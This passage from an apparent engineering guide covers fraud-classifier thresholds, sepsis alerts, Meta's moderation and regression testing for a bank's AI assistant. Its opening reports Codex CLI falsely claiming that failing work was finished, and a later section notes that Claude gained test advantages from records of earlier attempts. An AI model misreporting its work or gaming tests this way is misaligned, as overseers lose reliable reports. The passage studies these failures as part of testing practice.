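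In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex CLI reported that it had finished and that all tests passed. Its own tests did pass, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. Dhuri had not planned the clash between the two rules, ran each case only once, and found all 11 steps in four projects. The study therefore shows that a plausible rule can lead an agent to report failing work as finished, but not how often. Dhuri also tested the agents against access controls, but they attempted forbidden actions too rarely to show whether the rules made a difference.

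### The view that written rules do little

Many researchers doubt that written rules help much. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi describes the evidence as mixed and cites Gloaguen and colleagues, who found that instruction files did not consistently help coding agents solve tasks but increased their costs by more than 20%. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites similar results, in which machine-written files did not improve performance and human-written ones improved it only marginally. These findings seem to contradict the 59 successes out of 60.

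Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the four kinds of guidance, the rules changed the form of the code in nearly every run. Functional tests alone would have missed this effect, because 238 of the 240 runs passed them. An operator can use a written rule to tell a model which of several workable options to choose, but the rule is less likely to help the model solve a problem that it couldn't solve before. The bank's assistant can already describe an appeals process, so a rule can help with this kind of failure.

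The studies also seem to disagree about how reliably models follow rules. Sharma gave a coding agent an instruction file for each of 300 tasks, and it finished only 67.0% of them without breaking any instruction that the checks covered. This looks far worse than 59 out of 60, but each task could involve many instructions. If 20 of them applied to a task and the agent followed each one 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all 20 in 67% of tasks. The two results are therefore compatible. (Sharma didn't run the agent without the file, so the 67.0% doesn't show how much the written rules contributed.)

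When Sharma converted the instructions into 788 checks and let the agent correct its work up to five times, compliance rose to 88.3%. When a second language model reviewed the work against the same instructions, compliance was only 50.3%, lower than with no reviewer. These figures favour the checks, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to score the results. The share of tasks solved, an independent measure, rose by less, from 53.0% without the checks to 57.3% with them, while the median time per task rose from 185 to 240 seconds. The projects' instruction files were machine-written, so files that developers write themselves may be harder to convert.

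A written rule guarantees nothing, as the sceptics say, but one clear rule with its priority stated can change a model's behaviour almost every time. That is reliable enough for the format of an identifier. For the bank, though, a failure rate of 2% would mean 400 false denials a month, so a hard check or a redesign is worth the extra work if it can prevent most of them.

### What the bank should do

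The bank should change its software so that a merchant that switches processors keeps its history with each customer. The replays showed that the missing history caused most of the high score, so this change would address the cause and also protect merchants that have never complained. It would keep the fraud checks running, unlike an exemption for the hospital, and would not affect decisions about merchants that haven't switched, unlike a higher threshold.

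The main objection is that a criminal who registered a false change of processor would inherit a trusted merchant's history. The software should therefore transfer the history only after the merchant team approves the change. The team already approves these changes, so the transfer can happen automatically and nobody has to remember to tell the fraud team.

Suppose the new software takes six weeks to build and test. At 340 wrongful blocks a week, waiting for it would mean about 2,040 more. An engineer can link the twelve affected merchants' old and new codes by hand in an afternoon, and can delete a wrong link in seconds. This is a point fix, and it is the right thing to do today. OpenAI likewise edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it restored the previous model.

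The twelve links won't help the next merchant that changes processor. If sixty merchants change each year and a fifth of them have problems, the bank can expect one or two more cases in six weeks, each with about 28 wrongful blocks a week. The merchant team could send the engineer a list of approved changes every morning. That depends on somebody remembering to send it and somebody else reading it, which is acceptable for six weeks but not permanently.

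Deleting the outdated page takes minutes and prevents most of the assistant's false denials, but at a failure rate of 0.5% there would still be 100 a month. The strongest fix, and one of the easiest, is for the bank's software to add the same notice, with a link to the appeals form, below every reply about a blocked payment, whatever the model has written. Unlike the filter, the notice doesn't require software to recognise a false statement, and it does no harm below a correct reply. A few customers will read a denial followed by a link that contradicts it, which is confusing, but they will be able to appeal.

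The engineers could also add a written rule about appeals, but they should first replay the conversations with the page removed. If the rule doesn't lower the remaining 0.5%, they should leave it out, since every rule makes the prompt harder to maintain.

Once complaints stop, the bank may be tempted to postpone the new software and keep relying on the twelve links. The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends making one named person, never a committee, responsible for each action, with a deadline and enough authority to complete it. The bank should do this for the new software, and the same person should remove the links once the software works.

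## Changing a decision threshold

The bank's new software should stop the wrongful blocks that follow a change of processor, but the bank will still block some honest customers for other reasons. Eventually, a manager will suggest raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90. The change takes one edit and will reduce complaints, but it will also let more fraud through.

Suppose the bank handles 1,000,000 online payments in a month, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. (Fraud is more common online, so the bank blocks a larger share of these than of its payments as a whole.)

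| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds blocked | 1,600 | 1,300 |
| Frauds missed (false negatives) | 400 | 700 |
| Good payments blocked (false positives) | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Good payments allowed | 993,000 | 996,000 |

Raising the threshold releases 3,300 payments, of which 3,000 are honest and 300 fraudulent. The share of blocked payments that are fraudulent rises from 24% to 39%, but the classifier is no better at telling fraud from honest spending, because it gives each payment the same score as before.

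A common measure of that ability is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen honest payment. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the bank needs a better model or better inputs, such as the payment history it lost when the hospital changed processor.

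### Choosing by expected cost

If a missed fraud costs the bank $400, the 300 extra missed frauds cost $120,000. The higher threshold also avoids 3,000 wrongful blocks, so it is cheaper only if a wrongful block costs more than $40.

| Cost of a wrongful block | Total cost at 0.80 | Total cost at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $235,000 | $310,000 |
| $40 | $360,000 | $360,000 |
| $60 | $460,000 | $400,000 |

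Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the action with the lower expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *F* the cost of a wrongful block and *M* the cost of a missed fraud. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average and allowing costs *pM*. Blocking is therefore at least as cheap when

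*p* ≥ *F* / (*F* + *M*)

With costs of $40 and $400, the bank should block any payment with at least a 9.1% chance of being fraudulent. This matches the break-even point above, because 300 of the 3,300 payments between the two thresholds, or 9.1%, are frauds. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both would not change the threshold. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two errors cost the same, but it is the default in scikit-learn, a popular programming library. Scikit-learn's guide *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* warns that this default is probably not the best choice for a given task.

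It can therefore be right to refuse a payment that is probably legitimate, especially a large one. In one of Elkan's examples, refusing a legitimate card payment costs the card company $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains $20. Approving a payment earns 2% of its value if it is legitimate and loses all of it if it is fraudulent. With these figures, the company should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 23%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is at least about 4%, so using a single threshold for all amounts is a simplification.

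### When a score has to be a probability

The rule gives a probability, but the bank's threshold applies to a score. The probability can serve as the threshold only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 85% of payments scored 0.85 are fraudulent. The bank's scores are not calibrated, since only 9.1% of payments scored between 0.80 and 0.90 are fraudulent. If the rule gave 0.091 and an engineer entered that as the new threshold, the bank would block every payment that scored above 0.091, and most of those payments would probably be honest.

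The bank can still choose a good threshold without calibrated scores, as long as higher scores generally mean more fraud. It can count both kinds of error at each threshold on past payments with known outcomes, then pick the threshold whose errors cost the least. Elkan recommends a similar approach for a type of classifier whose probabilities are usually too extreme but whose rankings tend to be right. The bank should try many thresholds, because comparing only 0.80 and 0.90 would not show whether 0.86 is cheaper than both.

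The bank needs calibrated scores to apply the formula directly, for example to vary the cut-off with the amount of each payment. Engineers can calibrate the scores by grouping past payments by score and replacing each score with the share of payments in its group that were fraudulent.

### One vivid complaint

Suppose a wrongful block costs the bank an average of $15 in staff time and lost business, and at that cost the bank should keep the threshold at 0.80. Then the bank blocks a patient's deposit for an operation, the operation is cancelled, and the chief executive hears about it. The payment scored 0.83, so a threshold of 0.90 would have let it through.

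If the bank raises the threshold for this reason, it will lose an extra $75,000 a month. Even if the cancelled operation costs the bank $5,000, that raises the average cost of the month's 5,000 wrongful blocks by only $1, to $16. The victims of the 300 extra frauds are harder to picture, because none of them will know that a higher threshold let the fraud through.

The complaint may still be useful. If the bank's $15 figure leaves out what patients lose when a block delays treatment, it is too low, and the bank should find out how often such delays happen. For this hospital's patients, though, restoring the payment history is the better fix.

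A bank that counts only complaints as false positives would make the opposite mistake and set its threshold far too low. Nine of the 340 customers in the earlier search complained, and at that rate 5,000 wrongful blocks would produce about 132 complaints. The bank needs to estimate its false positives by checking a random sample of blocked payments.

### The Epic sepsis alert

Hospitals have had a similar problem with alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

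Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the threshold Michigan used, which was within Epic's suggested range, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In round numbers, it caught 840 cases, missed 1,700 and raised 6,100 false alerts.

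Michigan could have lowered the threshold to catch more cases, but that would have caused even more false alerts. The model's AUC was 0.63, which means a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it only 63% of the time, so no threshold could have made the model both sensitive and precise.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Hospitals have to agree on a definition of sepsis before they can choose a threshold, because the definition determines which alerts are false.

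Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it using data from its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, with each system's threshold set to catch 60% of cases.

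| | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new model did better on both measures at every site, unlike a change of threshold. It still produced many false alerts. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours. The comparison excludes the 10% to 30% of cases in which patients developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. It also doesn't show whether the alerts saved lives.

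The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The share of correct alerts also depends on how common sepsis is. The model was better at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Ohio (AUC 0.92) than at Oregon Health & Science University (0.85). Yet only 20% of MetroHealth's alerts were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

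In August 2025, Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations used the second version and more than 100 still used the original.

### How a good threshold goes stale

A threshold can become wrong even if nobody changes it. Suppose a wrongful block costs the bank $30, so 0.80 is the cheaper threshold, and then online fraud halves. The payments between 0.80 and 0.90 now include only about 150 frauds, which would cost $60,000 to let through, and still include about 3,000 honest payments. The break-even cost of a wrongful block falls from $40 to about $20, below the actual $30, so 0.90 becomes the cheaper threshold.

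Elkan shows how to correct a calibrated probability when the overall rate of fraud changes. The engineer converts the probability to odds and multiplies them by the new overall odds of fraud divided by the old. This works only if frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. The hospital's change of processor broke that condition, because honest payments began to look like fraud. When this happens, the bank has to count the errors again using recent payments.

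Engineers can also test how a classifier would perform if the population changed. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes a way to evaluate medical classifiers over a range of possible populations, taking into account how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives.

Retraining a model can change the scores it gives, so the old threshold may no longer suit it. If a new classifier gives 0.70 to payments that the old one scored at 0.80, a bank that keeps its old threshold will block fewer payments, even though nobody decided to relax the rules. The bank should choose the threshold again for each new version and record the costs and fraud rate it assumed, so that later engineers can tell when those assumptions no longer hold.

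### Thresholds for groups and segments

The expected-cost rule sometimes gives different thresholds for different kinds of payment. If wrongly blocking a hospital payment costs $200 because it delays treatment, and a missed fraud still costs $400, the bank should block the payment only when the chance of fraud is at least 33%. The threshold is 9.1% for payments where a wrongful block costs $40.

Getting enough data to evaluate a threshold can be difficult. Suppose the bank handles 20,000 hospital payments a month, including ten frauds, and a proposed threshold would miss three of them. The estimated miss rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A year of data might include 120 frauds and narrow the interval to between 22% and 39%, but the oldest payments may no longer resemble current ones. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes a practical compromise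 for measuring wrongful removals on Facebook and Instagram. When a category has too few samples, the company uses the accuracy of the next broader category.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a threshold is unfair to a group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) criticises tests that flag any gap above a fixed size, because they treat a group of 10 the same as one of 10,000, and proposes a test that adapts to the size of the group. But some groups are too small for any test. If a lender rejects half of all applicants, four people from one group would all be rejected by chance about 6% of the time, so that result would not meet the usual 5% standard of evidence. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be for such a test to detect it in a group of a given size.

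If a single threshold wrongly blocks one group more often, the bank could set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the rates of wrongful blocks. Two customers with the same score might then be treated differently, and the results might still be unequal. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) considers two groups that are identical except that decisions about one contain more random error. If an operator selects the same share of each group, the selections from the noisier group are worth less on average. At the bank, scores may be noisier for new customers, so blocking them at the same rate as everyone else would stop less fraud and block more honest people.

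Thresholds based on race or sex also raise legal problems. In US law, openly setting a separate threshold for each racial group is open to a claim of disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A segment that looks neutral, such as a postcode, can raise the same concern if it is mostly a proxy for membership of a protected group.

Tests for such stand-ins can also have a threshold problem. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) considers a test that flags a pattern in the data if at least 95% of the people who fit it belong to one group. To be flagged, a pattern has to be 4.75 times as common among members as among everyone else if the group makes up 80% of the population, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%. The test would therefore miss many stand-ins for small minorities. The paper proposes requiring the same strength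 of evidence for every group. It also notes that reviewers have accepted the use of credit scores even though the scores differ clearly between demographic groups, so a statistical link does not settle the legal question. The bank would need legal advice before using any segment closely tied to a protected group.

### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove fewer posts by mistake. It had been removing millions of items a day, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals were wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how Meta raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing content, and sometimes added further review. By the end of March, mistakes in the United States had halved. By the second quarter they had fallen by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter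 2025* (2025).

These figures don't show how much the thresholds contributed. Meta had also turned off some error-prone systems, improved others, and started to rely more on users to report less serious violations. Meta also makes fewer mistakes when it removes less, even if it is no more accurate. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reported that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million a year later. At the same error rate, that drop alone would have cut mistakes in the category by 54%.

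The share of removals that are correct is more informative. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% and 92% by mid-2026. The share of wrong removals was therefore less than 10% on Facebook and less than 13% on Instagram in the earlier report, and about 9% and 8% in the later one. Because the earlier figures are only upper limits, they don't show whether the share fell or by how much. The two reports may also cover different kinds of removal.

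Meta measures the opposite error by prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to posts that break its rules. Most categories changed little, but violent and graphic content on Facebook rose:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | – |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
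| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence roughly tripled in eighteen months, but we can't tell how much of the increase is real because of the change in labelling. The clearest evidence of a trade-off is from the second quarter of 2025, when Meta attributed a further rise directly to its changes to reduce mistakes. Accuracy can also fall for unrelated reasons. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

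Outside groups see greater harm. Japan Today's *Threats to U.S. lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) describes a study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress. The group found that violent threats quadrupled between the six months before the changes and the six months after. Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both claims could be true, because comments to politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook. A new US administration also took office in the month of the changes, which may have increased threats regardless of what Meta did.

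The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts to Instagram as hateful or extremist. Instagram removed 19 of them, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* (2026). The test has no comparison from before Meta's policy shift, but the low removal rate raises doubts about relying more on users' reports.

Meta also loosened some of its speech rules in the same month. Posts that the new rules allow no longer count towards prevalence, so prevalence could fall even if people see the same posts. To isolate the effect of the thresholds, Meta could keep the old thresholds for a small random sample of posts, judge all posts by the same rules, and compare both kinds of error.

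## Turning the failure into a regression test

An engineer who restores an old help page from a backup could bring back the assistant's false denials months after the bank stopped them. The bank therefore needs regression tests for both of its failures. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends that the team responsible for an incident write its test, and that the whole suite run on a schedule and whenever anyone changes the files that steer the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

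### Building the test case

The recorded conversation may have fourteen messages, most of them irrelevant to the failure. An engineer removes one message at a time, reruns the rest, and restores any message whose removal lowers the failure rate. The shortened case might contain only one question about a blocked payment, the outdated help page, and the instruction to give definite answers. A short case takes less compute to run and is easier to understand when it fails two years later.

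The engineer then replaces the patient's name, account number and medical details with invented ones, but keeps whatever caused the failure. If the invented patient has no payment history, every merchant will look unknown, and the classifier may block the payment even after the repair. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing business agents, has a subject expert review each redacted case, and the case must keep the gaps, conflicts and errors of the original data.

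Next, the bank has to state specifically what counts as acceptable. The reply must tell the customer how to appeal and must not say or imply that the block is final. "The assistant answers correctly" would be too vague. Anthropic considers a task good enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If one accepts "you're welcome to contact us about this" and the other doesn't, the bank has to decide what it owes its customers before it can test the reply. The payment test should pass if the bank allows the payment. It shouldn't require the score of 0.34 from the replay, because a retrained classifier may give a different score and still be right.

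Something then has to compare each result with the standard:

| Grader | Use at the bank | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The decision on the payment is "allow" | Rejects correct answers in another form |
| Code | The notice below the reply has a working link to the appeals form | Checks only what the programmer specified |
| Another language model | The reply doesn't deny, in any wording, that an appeal exists | Makes mistakes, and varies between runs |
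| A person | Disputed replies, and a sample of the model's verdicts | Slow and expensive |

Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible and with a model where necessary, and using people sparingly to check the results. It also advises grading what an agent produced instead of the steps it took, since agents often find valid routes that the test's designer didn't expect. Some steps do matter, though, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must never delete a file before backing it up.

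### Writing variants

A test that uses only one hospital's payment would pass even if an engineer had just exempted that hospital, so the bank also needs test cases that look different but would fail for the same reason.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a systematic way of writing tests, in *Beyond Accuracy*. They listed the abilities a language system needs, such as understanding negation, and tested each one in up to three ways. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the result, such as the name of a city. A directional test makes a change that should move the result in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The last two come from metamorphic testing in software engineering. They work even when nobody knows the right answer to each case, because they compare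 two outputs.

A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces "I didn't love the food" and hundreds of similar test cases. Commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged the sentiment of 90% to 100% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

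For the bank, the variants might be:

| Variant | Type | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A school changes processor, with the merchant team's approval | Invariance | Same decision as before the change |
| A water company does the same, and its bills vary each month | Invariance | Same decision as before the change |
| A patient asks about appeals with a spelling mistake | Invariance | The reply still explains how to appeal |
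| A fraudster poses as the hospital and claims to have a new processor, without approval | Directional | Blocked, with a score no lower than for any other unknown merchant |

The fraudster case is necessary because a classifier that never blocked anything would pass the two payment tests above. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested web search in its Claude assistant. Testing only questions that need a search could have produced a model that searched for almost everything, so the team added questions the model should answer from memory.

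Even a large set of such variants tests only one mechanism, and says little about failures nobody has seen.

### Showing that the test can fail

Before relying on a test, the bank should run it on the archived faulty version and see it fail, because a test that never fails there can't show that the repair worked. If the old version fails in 10% of runs, 29 runs will usually be enough to see a failure.

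It is easy to write a test that passes no matter what the bank releases. An engineer may replay the assistant's stored reply instead of calling the assistant, or search for "cannot appeal" when the assistant actually said "this decision is final". Another common mistake is to write a test that catches a server error and carries on, because it may then report a pass.

A test that uses a single example can also miss a total failure. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studies open-source applications whose providers had withdrawn a model. It mentions a breed-identification feature that always answered "Golden Retriever" after the withdrawal, so a test with only a photo of a golden retriever would have passed.

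Engineers can find such gaps by damaging the system on purpose, which software testers call mutation testing. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts this to agents by altering the prompt, tools, model or context and counting how many of the damaged versions the tests catch. The bank could put the outdated page back, remove the notice about appeals, or disconnect the payment history. If the whole suite still passes after one of these changes, the bank has no working test for that failure.

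The bank should also include evidence that the test can be passed. Anthropic recommends keeping a reference answer that satisfies every grader. It also says that when a leading model fails a task in all of many runs, the task is usually broken.

### How many failures to allow

Each payment test needs only one run, but for the assistant, the bank has to decide how many times to run each test and how many failures to accept. Suppose one stored conversation produced a false denial in 10% of runs before the repair and in 0.5% after it.

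| Criterion | Repaired assistant passes | Unrepaired assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs, no failures | 90% | 12% |
| 30 runs, no failures | 86% | 4% |
| 60 runs, no failures | 74% | 0.2% |
| 60 runs, at most one failure | 96% | 1.4% |
| 100 runs, at most two failures | 99% | 0.2% |

Requiring more clean runs catches more unrepaired assistants but also rejects more repaired ones. A longer series that allows a small number of failures does better on both measures than requiring 20 or 30 clean runs.

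*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests 10 to 50 runs and, for safety-critical tasks, requires every run to succeed. With ten runs, the unrepaired assistant would still pass that test 35% of the time. If even one false denial is intolerable, the bank has to rely on the automatic notice about appeals.

Long series of test runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per complex run, each check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. He also allows a verdict of "inconclusive", so that a test with too few runs doesn't count as a pass.

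### A release rule for 500 tests

Suppose the suite has grown to 500 tests, each of which passes 99.5% of the time when nothing is wrong. All 500 pass only 8% of the time (0.995 to the power of 500). If the bank required every test to pass, it would hold up 92% of its sound releases. Staff would soon start rerunning failed tests until they passed, which would let real faults through.

A better rule depends on whether chance can affect the result. The classifier's decisions and the presence of the notice don't vary from run to run, so those tests must all pass. When a test of the assistant fails, engineers repeat the whole series once with fresh runs, and a second failure blocks the release. With this rule, about 99% of sound releases would pass even if chance could affect all 500 tests. Repeating the series makes the test less sensitive, because a real fault that makes each series fail 95%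 of the time makes both fail only 90% of the time.

Another option is to let a fixed share of tests fail. The release gate in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) requires at least 95% of safety tests to pass. With 40 safety tests, the same two could fail in every release. This is a poor rule for regression tests, because each one guards against a failure that has already hurt somebody. Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, analyses such rules but reserves them for tests that all imperfectly measure one overall quality. Mandatory requirements belong in separate checks that must all pass.

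Pollanen also calculates how much less evidence tests provide when their errors tend to coincide. In one hypothetical search for ten good models among 1,010, a model that passes eight independent tests has a 99% chance of being good. If the scores behind the tests have a correlation of 0.5, reaching the same confidence takes 5,182 tests, which also reject more than 90% of the good models. Although these figures are calculated rather than measured, they are a good reason not to count 200 payments from one template as 200 separate pieces of evidence.

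### When the grader is wrong

The table of pass criteria assumes a perfect grader. Suppose instead that a language model grades the replies, misses 10% of false denials and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable replies. The repaired assistant would then appear to fail 2.4% of the time, nearly five times its true rate. It would meet the criterion of at most two failures in 100 runs only 56% of the time, instead of 99%.

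A person can correct most of this by reading the flagged replies, only two or three in every 100. Missed denials are harder to find because nobody reads the replies that passed. The bank can measure both error rates by giving the grader replies that people have labelled, including false denials from the faulty version. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues for reporting both rates, because a grader that accepts everything never rejects good work. Anthropic also suggests letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to judge.

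Graders written in code can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic advises reading the transcripts of failed runs before believing a score.

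Upgrading a model grader can introduce new errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether search results are relevant. With one prompt, Llama 3.1 got 6.7% of the judgements wrong that Llama 3 had got right. The bank should therefore never upgrade the assistant and its grader at the same time, or it won't know which upgrade changed the results.

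### When a new model breaks old cases

A new model can be better on average and still fail on cases the old one got right, which researchers call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong et al., 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right 78.3% of the time, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those differences are images that the first classifier got right and the second gets wrong, replacing the first with the second adds errors on 5.2% of the images without changing overall accuracy.

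Language models do this as well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, ran 900 tasks 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a task as changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but only 11.3% of those tasks improved and 8.3% got worse. In all six comparisons where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of tasks got worse. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models had room to change, so the bank might see fewer flips. But a minor update isn't necessarily safe, since *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall gain was small.

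The grader's strictness affects the result. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict grading but by only 0.04 when the grader ignored superficial formatting differences. Strict grading is needed if a program will read the replies, but a customer may not notice these formatting differences.

One run per case is a poor way to find negative flips. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared two small Llama models on about 2,000 questions. A single run of each missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were not reliable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a coding agent's overall score could also differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points from one run to another, so an apparent gain of two or three points may be noise.

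Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested whether warning signs, such as low confidence in the new model's answer, could predict which cases an update would break in small open models. None worked for every task and update. Sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model gave a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss. The bank therefore has to rerun its own cases to find out which ones an update breaks.

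A team has more control over its own classifier. Yan and colleagues trained a new image model to stay close to the old one, especially where the old one was right. Negative flips, which are images the old model got right and the new one got wrong, fell from 6.44% to 2.35% of images, while the overall error rate barely changed.

With a rented model, the bank can ask for a fixed version, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends, but only until the provider withdraws it. Good tests make the eventual move to another model quicker. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the software company Tursio took a couple of months to change models the first time, then cut this to a couple of weeks by using tests to find the prompts that needed repair.

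### Keeping the tests out of the fix

Once engineers have used a case to adjust a prompt or retrain a model, that case can no longer serve as a held-out test. For example, if the bank retrains its classifier on all 340 wrongful blocks, it has none left to test the new version.

The bank should set aside all the cases from some merchants before anyone starts on the fix. Payments to the same hospital are so alike that including some in the training data would reveal the answers for the rest. Holding back four of the twelve merchants would leave about 113 payments for the final check.

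*Agentic Behavior Engineering* restricts access to these held-out cases so that nobody can tune prompts against them. When engineers have to open one to find out why a release failed, they move it to the ordinary regression suite, where it can still catch the old failure, and replace it with a new held-out case.

Agents can find the answers to a test on their own. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records that earlier attempts had left in the project's version history. If the bank's assistant keeps notes between conversations, it could gain a similar advantage, so engineers should clear its memory before every run.

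## Confirming that the fix works in use

Passing regression tests shows that a fix works on the cases engineers thought to store, but customers will bring others. The bank therefore has to release its new software in a way that limits the damage if it is faulty, and then find out whether the software is what stopped the wrongful blocks.

### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, engineers give a change to a small share of users first, then to more users only if nothing goes wrong. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that a change to an agent's harness deserves the same caution as a code change in a safety-critical system, including a staged release, a way to undo the change, and evidence that it caused any improvement.

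The bank can start with the twelve merchants whose old and new codes an engineer linked by hand. The engineer can remove one of those links and see whether the new software recognises the merchant without it. If it doesn't, restoring the link takes seconds. After a week without problems, the engineer removes a few more.

Trying a change on a small share of conversations reveals large faults but little else. Suppose the bank tries a new prompt for its assistant on 5% of its 20,000 monthly conversations. If the prompt raises the rate of false denials from 0.5% to 5%, the bank will see about 50 a month instead of five, and somebody will notice within days. But the bank will still see two or three if the prompt halves the rate, and a drop that small could easily be luck.

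The bank should decide before the release what would make it roll back the software, because afterwards the people who built it will find reasons to wait. One event may be enough. For example, if the software ever transfers a merchant's history without the merchant team's approval, the bank should switch it off at once.

Other conditions need a numerical threshold. The twelve merchants account for about 1,700 payments a week, and at the normal block rate of 0.30% the bank would block about five of them. If it rolls back the fix at 12 or more blocks in a week, chance alone will cause a rollback about once every 160 weeks. A return of the old fault at one merchant would add about 28 blocks, well over the threshold.

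Rolling back can also restore the failure the fix was meant to stop. If it does, the bank should return to its emergency measure, suspending automatic blocks for the affected merchants, while engineers find out what went wrong.

### How a useless fix can look successful

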